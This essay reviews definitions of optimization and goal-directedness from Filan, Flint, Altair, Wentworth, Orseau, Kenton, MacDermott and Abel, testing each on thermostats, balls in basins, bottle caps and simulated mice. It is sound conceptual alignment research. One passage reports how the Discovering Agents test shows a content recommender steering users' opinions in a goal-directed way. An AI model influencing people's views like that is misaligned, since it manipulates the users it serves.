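The same reader guessed that Hubinger and colleagues had required an explicit objective to exclude rocks, since anything maximizes some function if one can invent the function afterwards. He suggested requiring only that someone could work out the objective fairly directly from the mechanism, without simulating everything it does. This seems an improvement, but it makes the definition depend more on what counts as "search". The line of code produces one number after another and never compares them. If that is a search, it is hard to see why a thermostat is not searching when it brings a room step by step to 20°C.

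### Filan's review and the Go player

Filan still endorsed his post when he later reviewed it. He said it expressed a view that shapes his research, that whether something is an agent is a mechanical fact about how it works. He thought its main contribution was the question of what definition of optimization would avoid his counterexamples and, ideally, let someone check a controller without running it. As far as he knew, nobody had found such a definition, and he did not think the post had started a fruitful public discussion.

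This was a fair verdict on the internal-search definition, which refers to mechanisms but does not say precisely what counts as a search. Hubinger and colleagues themselves noted that optimization lacks a formal specification, which makes it hard to verify whether a network is optimizing. Others have continued to look for such a specification. *A new definition of optimizer* argues, much as Filan did, that people who want to detect optimizers in code would not want to flag leaves and toasters.

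In the cap and liver examples, the counterfactual definition attributes optimization where there seems to be none, or attributes the wrong kind. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case in which the definition misses a real optimizer. It adapts a thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible for the shooting even though she could not have avoided it.

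Filan imagined playing the board game Go, thinking through possible moves and choosing those that made him more likely to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo was standing behind him without his knowledge and would take over if Filan vanished or began to play very badly. If Filan has a 60 per cent chance of winning by himself and Shin would have a 99 per cent chance, Filan's presence raises his opponent's chance of winning from 1 per cent to 40 per cent. The counterfactual definition therefore implies that Filan is optimizing for his own defeat.

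One reader objected that if Filan wanted his side to win by any means, then playing on instead of letting Shin play was a failure to optimize for that. The reader suggested that he might have been optimizing for something else, such as winning by himself, but admitted that one could explain away anything this way unless the goals had to be simple. The objection also fits the story badly, because Filan did not know that Shin was there and so could not have chosen to let him play.

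The reader saw that mistaken beliefs were a problem and gave an example. A woman who loves paintings has spent her life in a room with a button. Everyone has told her, with convincing proofs, that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. Judged by results, her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid that conclusion, one could average the results over all the worlds that would have given her the same evidence, since in most of them the button would do what people said. But this requires deciding how likely each world is. Using the same probabilities for everybody would make people with different assumptions look foolish, and using the woman's own would require finding out what she believes.

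This kind of counterexample does not depend on beliefs. Suppose a house has a backup furnace with its own thermostat, which starts only if the main system fails and then also keeps the rooms at 20°C. Removing the main thermostat would not change the temperature, so by the counterfactual definition the main thermostat is not optimizing the temperature. Yet it works exactly as it did before anyone installed the backup. Powers's test gives a better answer because it traces what is actually opposing the cold, which is the main furnace. Filan thought that Flint's definition would also give the right answer about the Go game, though perhaps only if he were playing a weaker opponent.

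## The ball in a basin as an optimizing system

Bedau thought that a sound definition of goal-directedness had to exclude the marble in a bowl, and he treated the marble's tendency to settle as the problem. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defined optimization by this same tendency, using the example of a ball in a valley.

According to Flint, an optimizing system is a physically closed system that meets three conditions:

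1. It tends to move toward a target set, which may be a single state or a group of states.
2. It does so from anywhere in a basin of attraction that is larger than the target set.
3. It keeps heading for the same target set if something disturbs it on the way.

"Closed" means everything taking part is inside the boundary. To analyse the building of a house, Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, beds, a power supply, materials and a blueprint. The chamber tends toward a state that includes a finished house, and if someone sneaks in and removes a wall, the builders replace it. Yudkowsky had measured optimization by how improbable the outcome was. Flint's test is whether the system would still have reached the outcome after a disturbance, so a house that came together by chance would not count, however improbable it was.

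The definition doesn't mention an optimizer, and Flint's example of a tree shows why. He imagines a sealed plot of soil and air, 100 metres in each direction, with one tree growing in it. The plot can't be divided into a part that does the growing and a part that gets grown. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth. The tree's DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, but every cell has its own copy, altering one copy makes little difference, and DNA can do nothing without the cell around it. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's work on embedded agency also influenced Flint. They argue that an agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, and that theories with a hard boundary between the two have problems.

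### Flint's verdicts

| Example | Optimizing system? | Flint's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program searching for the square root of 2 | Yes | It still finds the answer if someone overwrites its current guess |
| Builders with materials and a blueprint | Yes | They repair whatever an intruder damages |
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push |
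| Tree in a sealed plot | Yes | It grows toward full size from a seed or a sapling, and after losing branches |
| Billiard balls in motion | No | Moving one ball changes where they come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in a new orbit |
| Capped bottle of water | No | The water only stays where it was, and a molecule moved outside does not return |
| Liver | The question has no answer | The whole person and the economy form an optimizing system, which need not contain a separate optimizer |

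The square-root program starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves it a little way down the slope of (x² − 2)², a quantity that is zero when x is √2. With the step size in Flint's code, each new guess is:

x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and later guesses rise slowly toward 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916 and the guesses come back down. Flint finds this program unusual because most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

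The program doesn't reach √2 from every number the computer can represent, although Flint says that the guess can start as any of them. From −1 it converges to −√2, and from 0 it never moves. From 30, the next two guesses are about −78 and 1,802, and later ones are even further away. This doesn't count against the definition, since he says that every basin has an edge, but the edge may not be where it seems to be, even for a few lines of code.

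Flint contradicts himself about satellites. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, but later in the essay he gives one as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and he counts such loops as target sets. His first answer was right. A satellite pushed onto a nearby path does not drift back to its original orbit, just as a frictionless pendulum does not return to its old swing after a knock. A satellite that fired thrusters to get back to its assigned position would be an optimizing system.

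Flint rejects Filan's question about the liver. A car cannot move without its fuel pump, he says, but it would be a mistake to ask whether the pump is what really moves the car. Filan replied in the comments that a liver plainly is an optimizer, because it does its jobs reliably and helps keep the body in balance. He had denied only that it optimizes his income. Flint's definition can accommodate this if the system is the whole body and the target is a normal blood sugar level. The definition helps less with Filan's original problem, because it applies only to a controller together with its surroundings, not to the code alone.

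### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. Duality is the extent to which the system can be separated into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target set while keeping it an optimizing system. Flint does not place a thermostat on these scales, but the heated house from the earlier sections is easy to place on them.

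| Scale | Ball in a valley | House with a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Low: it recovers from changes in position and speed, but a barrier stops it | Higher: it copes with cold weather and open windows, up to the furnace's capacity |
| Duality | Low: the ball's weight and the slope produce the motion together | High: the thermostat and furnace act on the air in the rooms |
| Retargetability | Low: someone would have to reshape or tilt the valley | High: someone can turn the dial |

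An electronic thermostat comes close to Flint's idea of a microscopic change. If it stores its set point of 20°C as the binary number 10100, changing one digit gives 11100, which is 28. The house then stays at 28°C as steadily as it did at 20°C.

To show that robustness is a matter of degree, Flint adds a robot to the valley and gives it the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone puts up a barrier, gravity cannot get the ball past it, but the robot can lift the ball over. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since changing a single bit of its code might disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suggests that this second kind of change may point toward something like agency.

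A marble run can be easy to retarget, however, without having any more agency than a valley. Suppose a light hinged flap in the channel sends every marble into the left-hand box. Moving the flap with a finger sends every later marble into the right-hand box. Duality has a similar complication. Flint expects a highly dualistic system to be easy to break by damaging the part that does the optimizing, but a house with a backup furnace and thermostat would stay warm if someone smashed the main thermostat, even though the heating equipment is quite separate from the air it heats.

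### A system with ten states

Imagine a toy with ten states, numbered 0 to 9, that changes state once a second. From states 1 to 7 it goes down by one. At 0 it stays put. States 8 and 9 lead to each other:

7 → 6 → 5 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0

8 ⇄ 9

Eight states, including 0 itself, lead to 0, so the basin has eight members and the target set has one. A toy that starts at 5 passes through 4, 3, 2 and 1 and stops at 0. If someone pushes it from 3 up to 6, it still gets to 0, but three seconds later. If someone pushes it from 3 to 8, it alternates between 8 and 9 forever. Flint says a system "dies" when it goes over the rim of its basin in this way. A push equally likely to leave the toy in any of the ten states would have a two in ten chance of killing it.

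The toy resembles the capped bottle if its rule is changed so that states 0 to 7 follow one another in a circle, with 8 and 9 as before. A toy that starts in one of these eight states stays among them, but the range of states it may be in never narrows, and if pushed to 8, it never returns. The basin and the target set are now the same eight states, so the toy is not an optimizing system.

A critical review posted below the essay points out that Flint's third condition is redundant. In the original toy, all eight states lead to 0, so we already know that a push from 3 to 6 will do no lasting harm. The reviewer adds that mathematicians already called such a target set an attractor, as Flint had acknowledged. His contribution was to use the idea to explain optimization.

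### How small is the target?

The eight-to-one ratio of basin states to target states depends on how we describe the toy. Suppose someone attaches a lamp with 1,000 levels of brightness that goes out at the first tick and stays out. If we include the lamp's brightness in the state, the basin has 8,000 members and the target set still has one, though the toy is no better at reaching 0. If we instead group states 0 to 7 as "low" and states 8 and 9 as "high", the basin and the target set both become the single state "low", and the toy fails the definition.

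Flint says that a table of moving billiard balls is not robust in any respect, because nudging one ball changes where they all stop. But if a state includes the balls' speeds, the table tends toward states in which every ball is still, and a nudge does not prevent that. Flint counts changes in speed when he discusses the ball in the valley, and he lets the tree finish in any of countless shapes, so he has no obvious reason to exclude the billiard balls from the optimizing systems because they can stop in different arrangements.

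The same problem arises with the universe's drift toward thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which matter and energy are spread as evenly as possible. Flint says this drift does not make the universe an optimizing system, or makes it at most an extremely weak one. Nearly all the possible arrangements of its matter are already close to equilibrium, so the target set is almost as large as the basin.

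The ball in the valley also fails by that method of counting. It settles only because friction turns its energy into heat, which can be distributed among atoms in a huge number of ways. Take the 5-gram marble from the earlier section, released 1 centimetre from the centre of its bowl. It gives off about 0.000025 joules as it settles. At room temperature, this doubles the number of possible arrangements of the surrounding atoms about nine million billion times. The marble's position narrows from anywhere within a centimetre of the bottom to within, say, a thousandth of a millimetre, which is only about 27 halvings. Counted atom by atom, the marble and its surroundings therefore move toward a larger set of states, as the universe does.

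In classical mechanics, a closed system never goes from a larger set of exact states into a smaller one, so no closed system could meet the definition if a state specified every atom. Flint recognises that anything sealed in a chamber eventually decays, and he suggests either assuming an outside source of power, which a tree already needs for light, or judging a system only up to a certain time. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of the path a system takes. These suggestions address slow decay, but the marble's problem arises in the few seconds it takes to settle.

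The best repair is to count only selected features, such as the ball's position. But then a metal bar heated at one end also qualifies, because its temperature evens out from any starting pattern. Flint could accept the bar as another weak case, but he would then need a new reason for excluding the universe.

A reader called Chantiel tested the definition with water in an upturned bottle cap. The water evaporates, so the cap ends up dry from a wide range of starting states. Chantiel added that Flint could not exclude such cases just for increasing the entropy, or disorder, of their surroundings, since people and robots do that whenever they work. Flint agreed that a container built to evaporate water from wherever someone poured it and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system. He compared it to a ball rolling downhill, which also has nothing resembling agency. His own bottle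 cap example was different because the cap was on a bottle and would do nothing to bring back a molecule that had escaped.

A capped bottle of water is an optimizing system if the target is a single pool, because when someone shakes it, the drops run down the sides and collect at the bottom. Flint's conclusion that it is not an optimizing system applies only to the target he chose, which was water anywhere inside the bottle. The definition can't classify an object until someone has specified both the features that make up its state and the target.

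The definition may also exclude some clear cases of optimization. A program can find the minimum of x² − 6x + 10 by setting the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and solving for x, which gives 3. It never improves a guess, and if someone altered a number halfway through, it would probably give the wrong answer. If we counted the computer as an optimizing system because it goes from many possible states to one with 3 in its memory, we would also have to count a computer running a program that always prints 3.

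### Altair's rankings and Wentworth's codes

Some goals have no final state, as Flint noted of the person earning money, whose bank balance can always be higher. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) avoids this problem by replacing the target set with a ranking of all the system's states. A system optimizes when it moves up the ranking. To measure how much it has optimized, Altair gives each state a probability representing an observer's expectations, then applies Yudkowsky's formula to the total probability of the states ranked at least as high as the one reached.

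Suppose we rank the toy's states by how close they are to 0 and treat all ten as equally likely. Six of the ten are at least as good as state 5, so state 5 scores 0.74 bits. State 0 scores 3.32 bits, so the toy gains 2.58 bits by running from 5 to 0. A push from 3 to 6 lowers its score by 0.81 bits, which it then recovers.

The optimization score depends on what the observer knew. Altair imagines dropping probes onto a foggy planet, where they roll away from where they land and gather in clusters. The clusters are surprising to an observer who doesn't know that the planet is covered in craters. Someone with a map of the craters would have expected them and would assign fewer bits of optimization to the same motion. Altair accepts this and says that one has to decide what to measure optimization against.

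Altair compares the probes with a rocket programmed to carry samples back to Earth. A probe reaches the bottom of a crater almost regardless of what is inside the probe, whereas a rocket needs particular machinery even to leave the ground. The number of bits does not reflect this difference, because it is calculated only from the ranking and the probabilities. When a reader suggested that a solar flare would count as optimization, Altair replied that it probably would, much as a ball rolling into a basin does, but that the really dangerous AI systems will be agents.

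Altair also finds a use for the word "optimizer", which Flint wanted to set aside. The wiki page *Optimization* defines an optimizer as a particular region of a system to which one can attribute the system's optimization. According to a companion page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, a system may optimize without containing any such region. This seems better than dropping the idea, because we can call the thermostat and furnace the optimizer in a heated house without having to find one in a tree.

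John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, started from Flint's example of building a house and described optimization as reducing the number of bits needed to describe the world. An efficient code uses short strings for common things, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model gives a state probability P, the best code for that model describes the state in −log₂P bits. Under a model in which houses are very likely, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so building the house shortens the description.

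We might choose a model for the toy that gives state 0 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other nine states 1/18. Describing state 0 then takes 1 bit and describing any other state takes about 4.2, so running from 5 to 0 shortens the toy's description by 3.2 bits. If the model gave state 5 the probability of 1/2 instead, the same run would lengthen the description by 3.2 bits. The choice of model therefore determines which state counts as the goal.

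Wentworth showed that minimizing the expected length of a state's description is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for each outcome. If we give each state a probability proportional to 2ᵘ, where u is its score, then every extra point of score shortens the description by one bit. The equivalence makes it easy to compare different accounts of optimization, but it does not help to decide whether the ball has a goal, because we can always choose a code after the ball stops that gives its final position a short description.

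A reader called localdeity objected that the amount of narrowing is also a poor guide to how hard something is. With ten heavy rocks and a wall of ten rows of ten cubbyholes, filling the top row narrows the possibilities exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but takes more work. Wentworth replied that the energy could have gone to other uses, so a full account should include the rest of the world. Localdeity's objection also applies to the ball. A robot that holds it at a chosen spot halfway up the slope narrows its position as much as gravity does by bringing it to the bottom, but only the robot has to keep working against the slope.

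In a comment on *Optimization at a Distance* (2022), Wentworth gave a reason to find such objects uninteresting. He said that a rock arguably optimizes itself, but throwing it into a room leaves the room basically the same. A ball in a valley likewise changes little except its own position, while a thermostat changes the temperature of a whole room. But affecting other things is not enough to show a goal, since James's magnet pulls in filings from a distance.

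According to a comment by Thomas Kwa, Wentworth's ultimate aim was to prove that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof. Such a theorem would connect the behaviour Flint describes with the inner workings Filan wanted to detect. It would need a strict definition of steering, or the magnet would be a counterexample.

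### A discovery or a change of subject

Chemists made a discovery when they put burning and rusting in the same class. The two look very different, but in both a material combines with oxygen, which explains why iron gets heavier as it rusts. The members of Flint's class of optimizing systems have less in common. A ball in a basin and a building under construction both converge on a small set of states, but for quite different reasons. The ball returns to the bottom because the slope pushes it there, while builders replace a missing wall because they notice that it is gone and have a plan that includes it.

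Nagel and Bedau asked whether the marble has a goal. Flint asks a different question, whether the ball and the valley together tend toward a small set of states. He accepts that they do, but he does not take this to show that anything in the system has a goal. He says that a tree is an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. Bedau could agree with everything Flint says about the ball and still deny that it has a goal.

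The critical review of Flint's essay argues that his definition of optimization leaves out what matters most about AI, which is that an agent can learn and so bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bacteria spreading an infection and runaway climate warming would both count as optimization, but the reviewer thinks they call for very different remedies from dangerous AI. This is a good objection to using the definition to identify dangerous AI systems, but it does not show that the definition is useless for other purposes.

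The definition is useful for working out how a process will end and what could stop it, because it directs attention to the edge of the basin. For example, someone could prevent the sealed chamber from producing a house by taking away the builders' food, but not by hiding some of the bricks every night, because the builders would find them again.

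## How recent formal definitions classify the same cases

Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have proposed tests for goals that someone could in principle carry out by calculation or experiment. The earliest, in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), compares how well a goal and a mechanical rule predict what a system does. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better than chance a goal predicts its actions. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that every such verdict depends on choices the observer must make first.

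In the table, "authors" marks a verdict that the paper itself gives. The other verdicts come from applying the paper's test.

| Test | Thermostat | Ball in a basin | Bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline between agent and device (authors) | Device, like the authors' falling stone | Undecided |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with the process that created it (authors) | Not an agent | Not an agent, like the authors' rock that blocks a pipe |
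| MacDermott and colleagues | Highest possible score | Highest possible score or zero, depending on the goal | Zero |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame (authors) | Depends on the frame, like the authors' rolling rock | Depends on the frame |

A very simple thermostat makes the tests easier to compare. Once an hour its sensor reads "cold" or "warm", each half the time, and the thermostat turns a heater on or off. The room is comfortable for the next hour if the heater is on after a cold reading or off after a warm one.

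### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues based their test on Dennett's intentional stance. A "device" model gives a rule for which output follows which input. An "agent" model names a goal and predicts the action that would best achieve it, allowing for some mistakes. They give the two kinds of model equal odds at the start and then apply Bayes' theorem:

P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

G is the probability that the agent models assign to the observed outputs, averaged over all the goals under consideration. D is the corresponding probability for the device models.

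The paper discusses three examples informally. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which is hard to explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. The thermostat is on a "knife edge" because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a network from the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Its rule is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, which strongly favors the goal-based description.

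The experimenters moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device models determined each move from the last move and the kind of square ahead, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
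|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The straight run to the magenta balloon makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The triangle that changed its target counts as an agent only because the model for that run allowed goals to change. With fixed goals, its agent score was 92.1, and it would have been classified as a "device".

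The classification of the triangle that turned at walls is less convincing. The paper acknowledges that one might say this triangle wanted to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals on the list. The random triangle also had to be put in one of the two classes, although neither kind of model predicted it well.

The two-action thermostat shows how much the choice of device models matters. Suppose it gets ten cold and ten warm readings and always responds correctly. The device model from the experiments learns separately what a system does in each situation. It assigns the correct response to a cold reading a probability of 1/2 the first time, 2/3 the second time, 3/4 the third time and so on. Over ten cold readings, these probabilities multiply to 1/11. The warm readings contribute another factor of 1/11, so D is 1/121.

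For the agent models, consider four goals: staying near 20°C, staying away from 20°C, getting as hot as possible and getting as cold as possible. These models have only one thing to learn, which is how reliably the system pursues its goal. Over 20 readings, the goal of staying near 20°C therefore gives 1/21. So does the goal of staying away from 20°C, because the formula allows for a system that chooses the worst action every time. The other two goals contribute almost nothing, so the average over the four is 1/42. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is then:

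(1/42) ÷ (1/42 + 1/121) = 0.74

After 100 readings the probability rises to 0.93. But the device models could instead have four fixed rules (always on, always off, on only when cold, on only when warm) and a single figure for how reliably the system follows its rule. Each rule then makes exactly the same predictions as one of the goals, so G equals D and the probability stays at 0.5 however many readings are taken. This result agrees with the paper's informal verdict. The comparison also shows that changing how the device models learn can move the thermostat's probability away from 0.5.

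Orseau and colleagues also considered using every possible computer program as a device model, with shorter programs getting more weight. But they noted that a program can contain a general method for working out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Penalising slow programs would help, but then everything might look like an agent, because the planning in the agent models isn't penalised. They suggested offsetting this by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. Such adjustments determine how borderline cases are classified, though they might not matter much for AlphaGo's network.

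The stone's classification also applies to a ball that swings back and forth across the bottom of its bowl before it stops. Saying that the ball "wants to be at the bottom" predicts where it will end up but not the swings. A ball in thick syrup is harder to classify because it goes straight to the bottom, much as the triangle went straight to the balloon, and the device models in the experiment had no equivalent of a slope.

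A bottle cap can do only one thing, so every model predicts its behavior with certainty and the probability stays at 0.5 for lack of evidence. The thermostat also gets 0.5, but because two good descriptions fit it equally well.

### Whether the system would change its policy

Kenton and colleagues criticise this test for considering only what a system actually does. A rock can be perfect for stopping the water in a pipe just because it happens to be the right size. They define an agent as something that would follow a different policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared less about price, but the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

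Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the squares are icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If p falls to 0.25, the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way and the same choice gives only a 0.30 chance, so a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. The mouse also switches to the left if q falls to 0.1.

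The full test separates each variable, such as the mouse's position, from its "mechanism", the rule that determines it. An experimenter then does the following:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, give the system a chance to learn about the change, and see whether its own rule changes.
2. Repeat this with the system's action cut off from all its effects. If the rule still changes, it was not changing because of what the action would bring about.
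3. Cut the suspected goal off from its own effects. If the rule still responds to changes in how the goal comes about, the system values the goal for its own sake.

The mouse passes, and the third step shows that its position is only a means of getting the cheese. If position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice was. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The procedure can fail if the assumptions do not hold. For example, it treats a person and a robot who share a goal as a single agent.

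"Discovering Agents" also applies its definition, on which an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects, to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The paper reaches the same conclusion about most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is usually frozen and does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

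The designers do all the adapting in the combined system, and they would pass the test without the thermostat. So the verdict shows that somebody had a goal for the thermostat, which even Taylor would have accepted, but leaves open whether the thermostat has one. Kenton and colleagues include the creation process because they want to detect goal-directed behaviour wherever it comes from. They used the test to question an earlier proposal for a content recommender that would maximize clicks predicted by a model of the user, which would supposedly give it no reason to change the user's opinions. But if the model is built from data about past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to content would change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. By this test, the system is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

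The bottle cap fails for the same reason as the rock. The cap and its manufacturer together pass, because a manufacturer who knew that bottles were getting wider would make wider caps. The ball also fails, because it would not start climbing if someone reshaped the bowl so that the way to the lowest point first led uphill. Unlike the cap, a ball in a natural valley has no designer who would have done things differently.

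The test correctly implies that income is not the goal of Filan's liver. If everyone began receiving the same income whether or not they were healthy, livers would go on working as before, and there is no reason to think evolution would redesign them.

However, even a very simple machine can pass. The thermostat described earlier, which swaps its own wires when the room leaves the range from 15°C to 25°C, would pass without its designer. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, the cooler would run until the room reached 15°C. The thermostat would then swap the wires, and the cooler would run only when the room was warm. The thermostat has only two rules, and it reaches the better one simply by switching when the other fails.

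### How well a goal predicts the actions

MacDermott and colleagues objected that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can contain an agent or not, depending on which variables someone has given that label. They also wanted a matter of degree, so they proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision it is:

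MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

π(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) ÷ the sum of e^(βU(d′, s)) over all n actions d′

Here s is what the system observes, d is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions available. U(d, s) is the action's expected utility, meaning how well it serves the supposed goal on average. β is how competently the system pursues that goal. At β = 0 the model predicts random choice, and as β grows, the predicted probability of the best action approaches 1. The term ln(1/n) is the score that pure guessing would get. The scores for multiple decisions are added together.

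*Measuring Goal-Directedness* works through an example with a mouse and some cheese, and the arithmetic is the same for the two-action thermostat:

1. Let U be +1 if the room will be comfortable and −1 if it will not.
2. The model then gives the correct action a probability of e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β).
3. A working thermostat always takes the correct action, so the model predicts it best as β goes to infinity. The probability becomes 1, and ln 1 = 0.
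4. Guessing between two actions gives ln(1/2) = −0.69. The score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

Faulty thermostats score as follows:

| Thermostat | Correct actions | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Switch sometimes sticks | 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Switches at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always on | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Wires crossed | 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

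The thermostat with crossed wires scores as high as the working one because the measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that some people would call such a system negatively goal-directed, and suggest adding a minus sign. The thermostat that is always on scores 0 for comfort but 0.69 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible.

The score also depends on the weather. In a winter so cold that the sensor always reads "cold", a working thermostat keeps the heater always on. Its behaviour then fits the goal of maximum heat just as well as the goal of 20°C, and it scores 0.69 for either. The authors warn that MEG reflects only how a system behaves in the observed conditions.

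Adding a backup furnace that starts whenever the main heater fails to come on in a cold room lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.35, although the main thermostat behaves exactly as before. After a cold reading, the room will now be comfortable whatever the thermostat does, so the goal no longer predicts its action. After a warm reading, turning the heater off still matters. The counterfactual definition of optimization had a similar problem with the backup furnace.

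The ball's score depends on what we count as its action. If the action is the direction of its next small movement, the ball scores 0.69 for the goal of getting closer to the bottom in the next instant, because it moves left when the bottom is on its left and right when the bottom is on its right, just as the mouse moves toward the cheese. But it scores 0 for the goal of being at the bottom a minute from now, because it would get there whichever way it moved first. So the broad basin that makes the ball an optimizing system under Flint's definition also removes the evidence that MEG measures.

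A bottle cap has one action, so it scores ln 1 = 0. If the action is instead the choice among 1,024 arrangements of plastic, only one of which keeps the water in, the score is ln 1,024 = 6.93 nats. That equals 10 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's formula gave, and it again measures the designer's choice, not the cap's. MEG can be calculated only after someone specifies who is deciding what.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 4-by-10 grid. A simulated agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes pushed it upward. The agent scored 2.4 for the goal the researchers had set when 10 per cent of its moves were random, and 0.2 when 50 per cent were.

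They also made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it, and the score of the best possible policy dropped from 37.8 for one square to 21.4 for two and 16.8 for three, though it rose slightly to 18.9 for four. When the algorithm chose the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to pursue a narrower goal.

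Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise MEG using minimal cases. In one, the mouse is in a maze with no cheese. Nothing it does can affect whether it gets any, so its score for cheese is 0 however it moves. MacDermott and colleagues regard this as a merit and say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean there is no goal. That is a fair answer, but MEG still gives Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole the same score as a cat asleep on a sofa.

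In another of these cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how someone sets up the model, and the ball's two scores support this.

They also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. It did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because running one of the networks on examples from each task would probably reveal which it had learned. That would mean the weights contained the information in a form the classifier could not use.

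### Verdicts that depend on a frame

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view by arguing that each of four conditions for agency depends on a prior choice. The conditions are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes. Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame.

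They point out that one could say a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of setting it to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires more than behaviour, because a reward that is zero whatever happens is consistent with everything any system does.

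*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* notes that one can draw the boundary of a thermostat in several places and interpret its goal in several ways. It does not work through a full example, but it is easy to construct one:

| Condition | A choice that lets the thermostat pass | A choice that makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and source of action | The boundary includes the furnace, so the heat comes from inside | The boundary includes only the metal strip, which the room's warmth bends |
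| Goal | A goal counts if it predicts the behaviour well | A goal counts only if no simple rule predicts the behaviour as well |
| Adaptation | Any change of output in response to input counts | Only a change in the rule that links input to output counts |

The stricter choice about adaptation is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, and they too say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. Under the looser choice, even a bottle cap adapts, because it pushes back harder when someone shakes a bottle of fizzy drink and the pressure rises.

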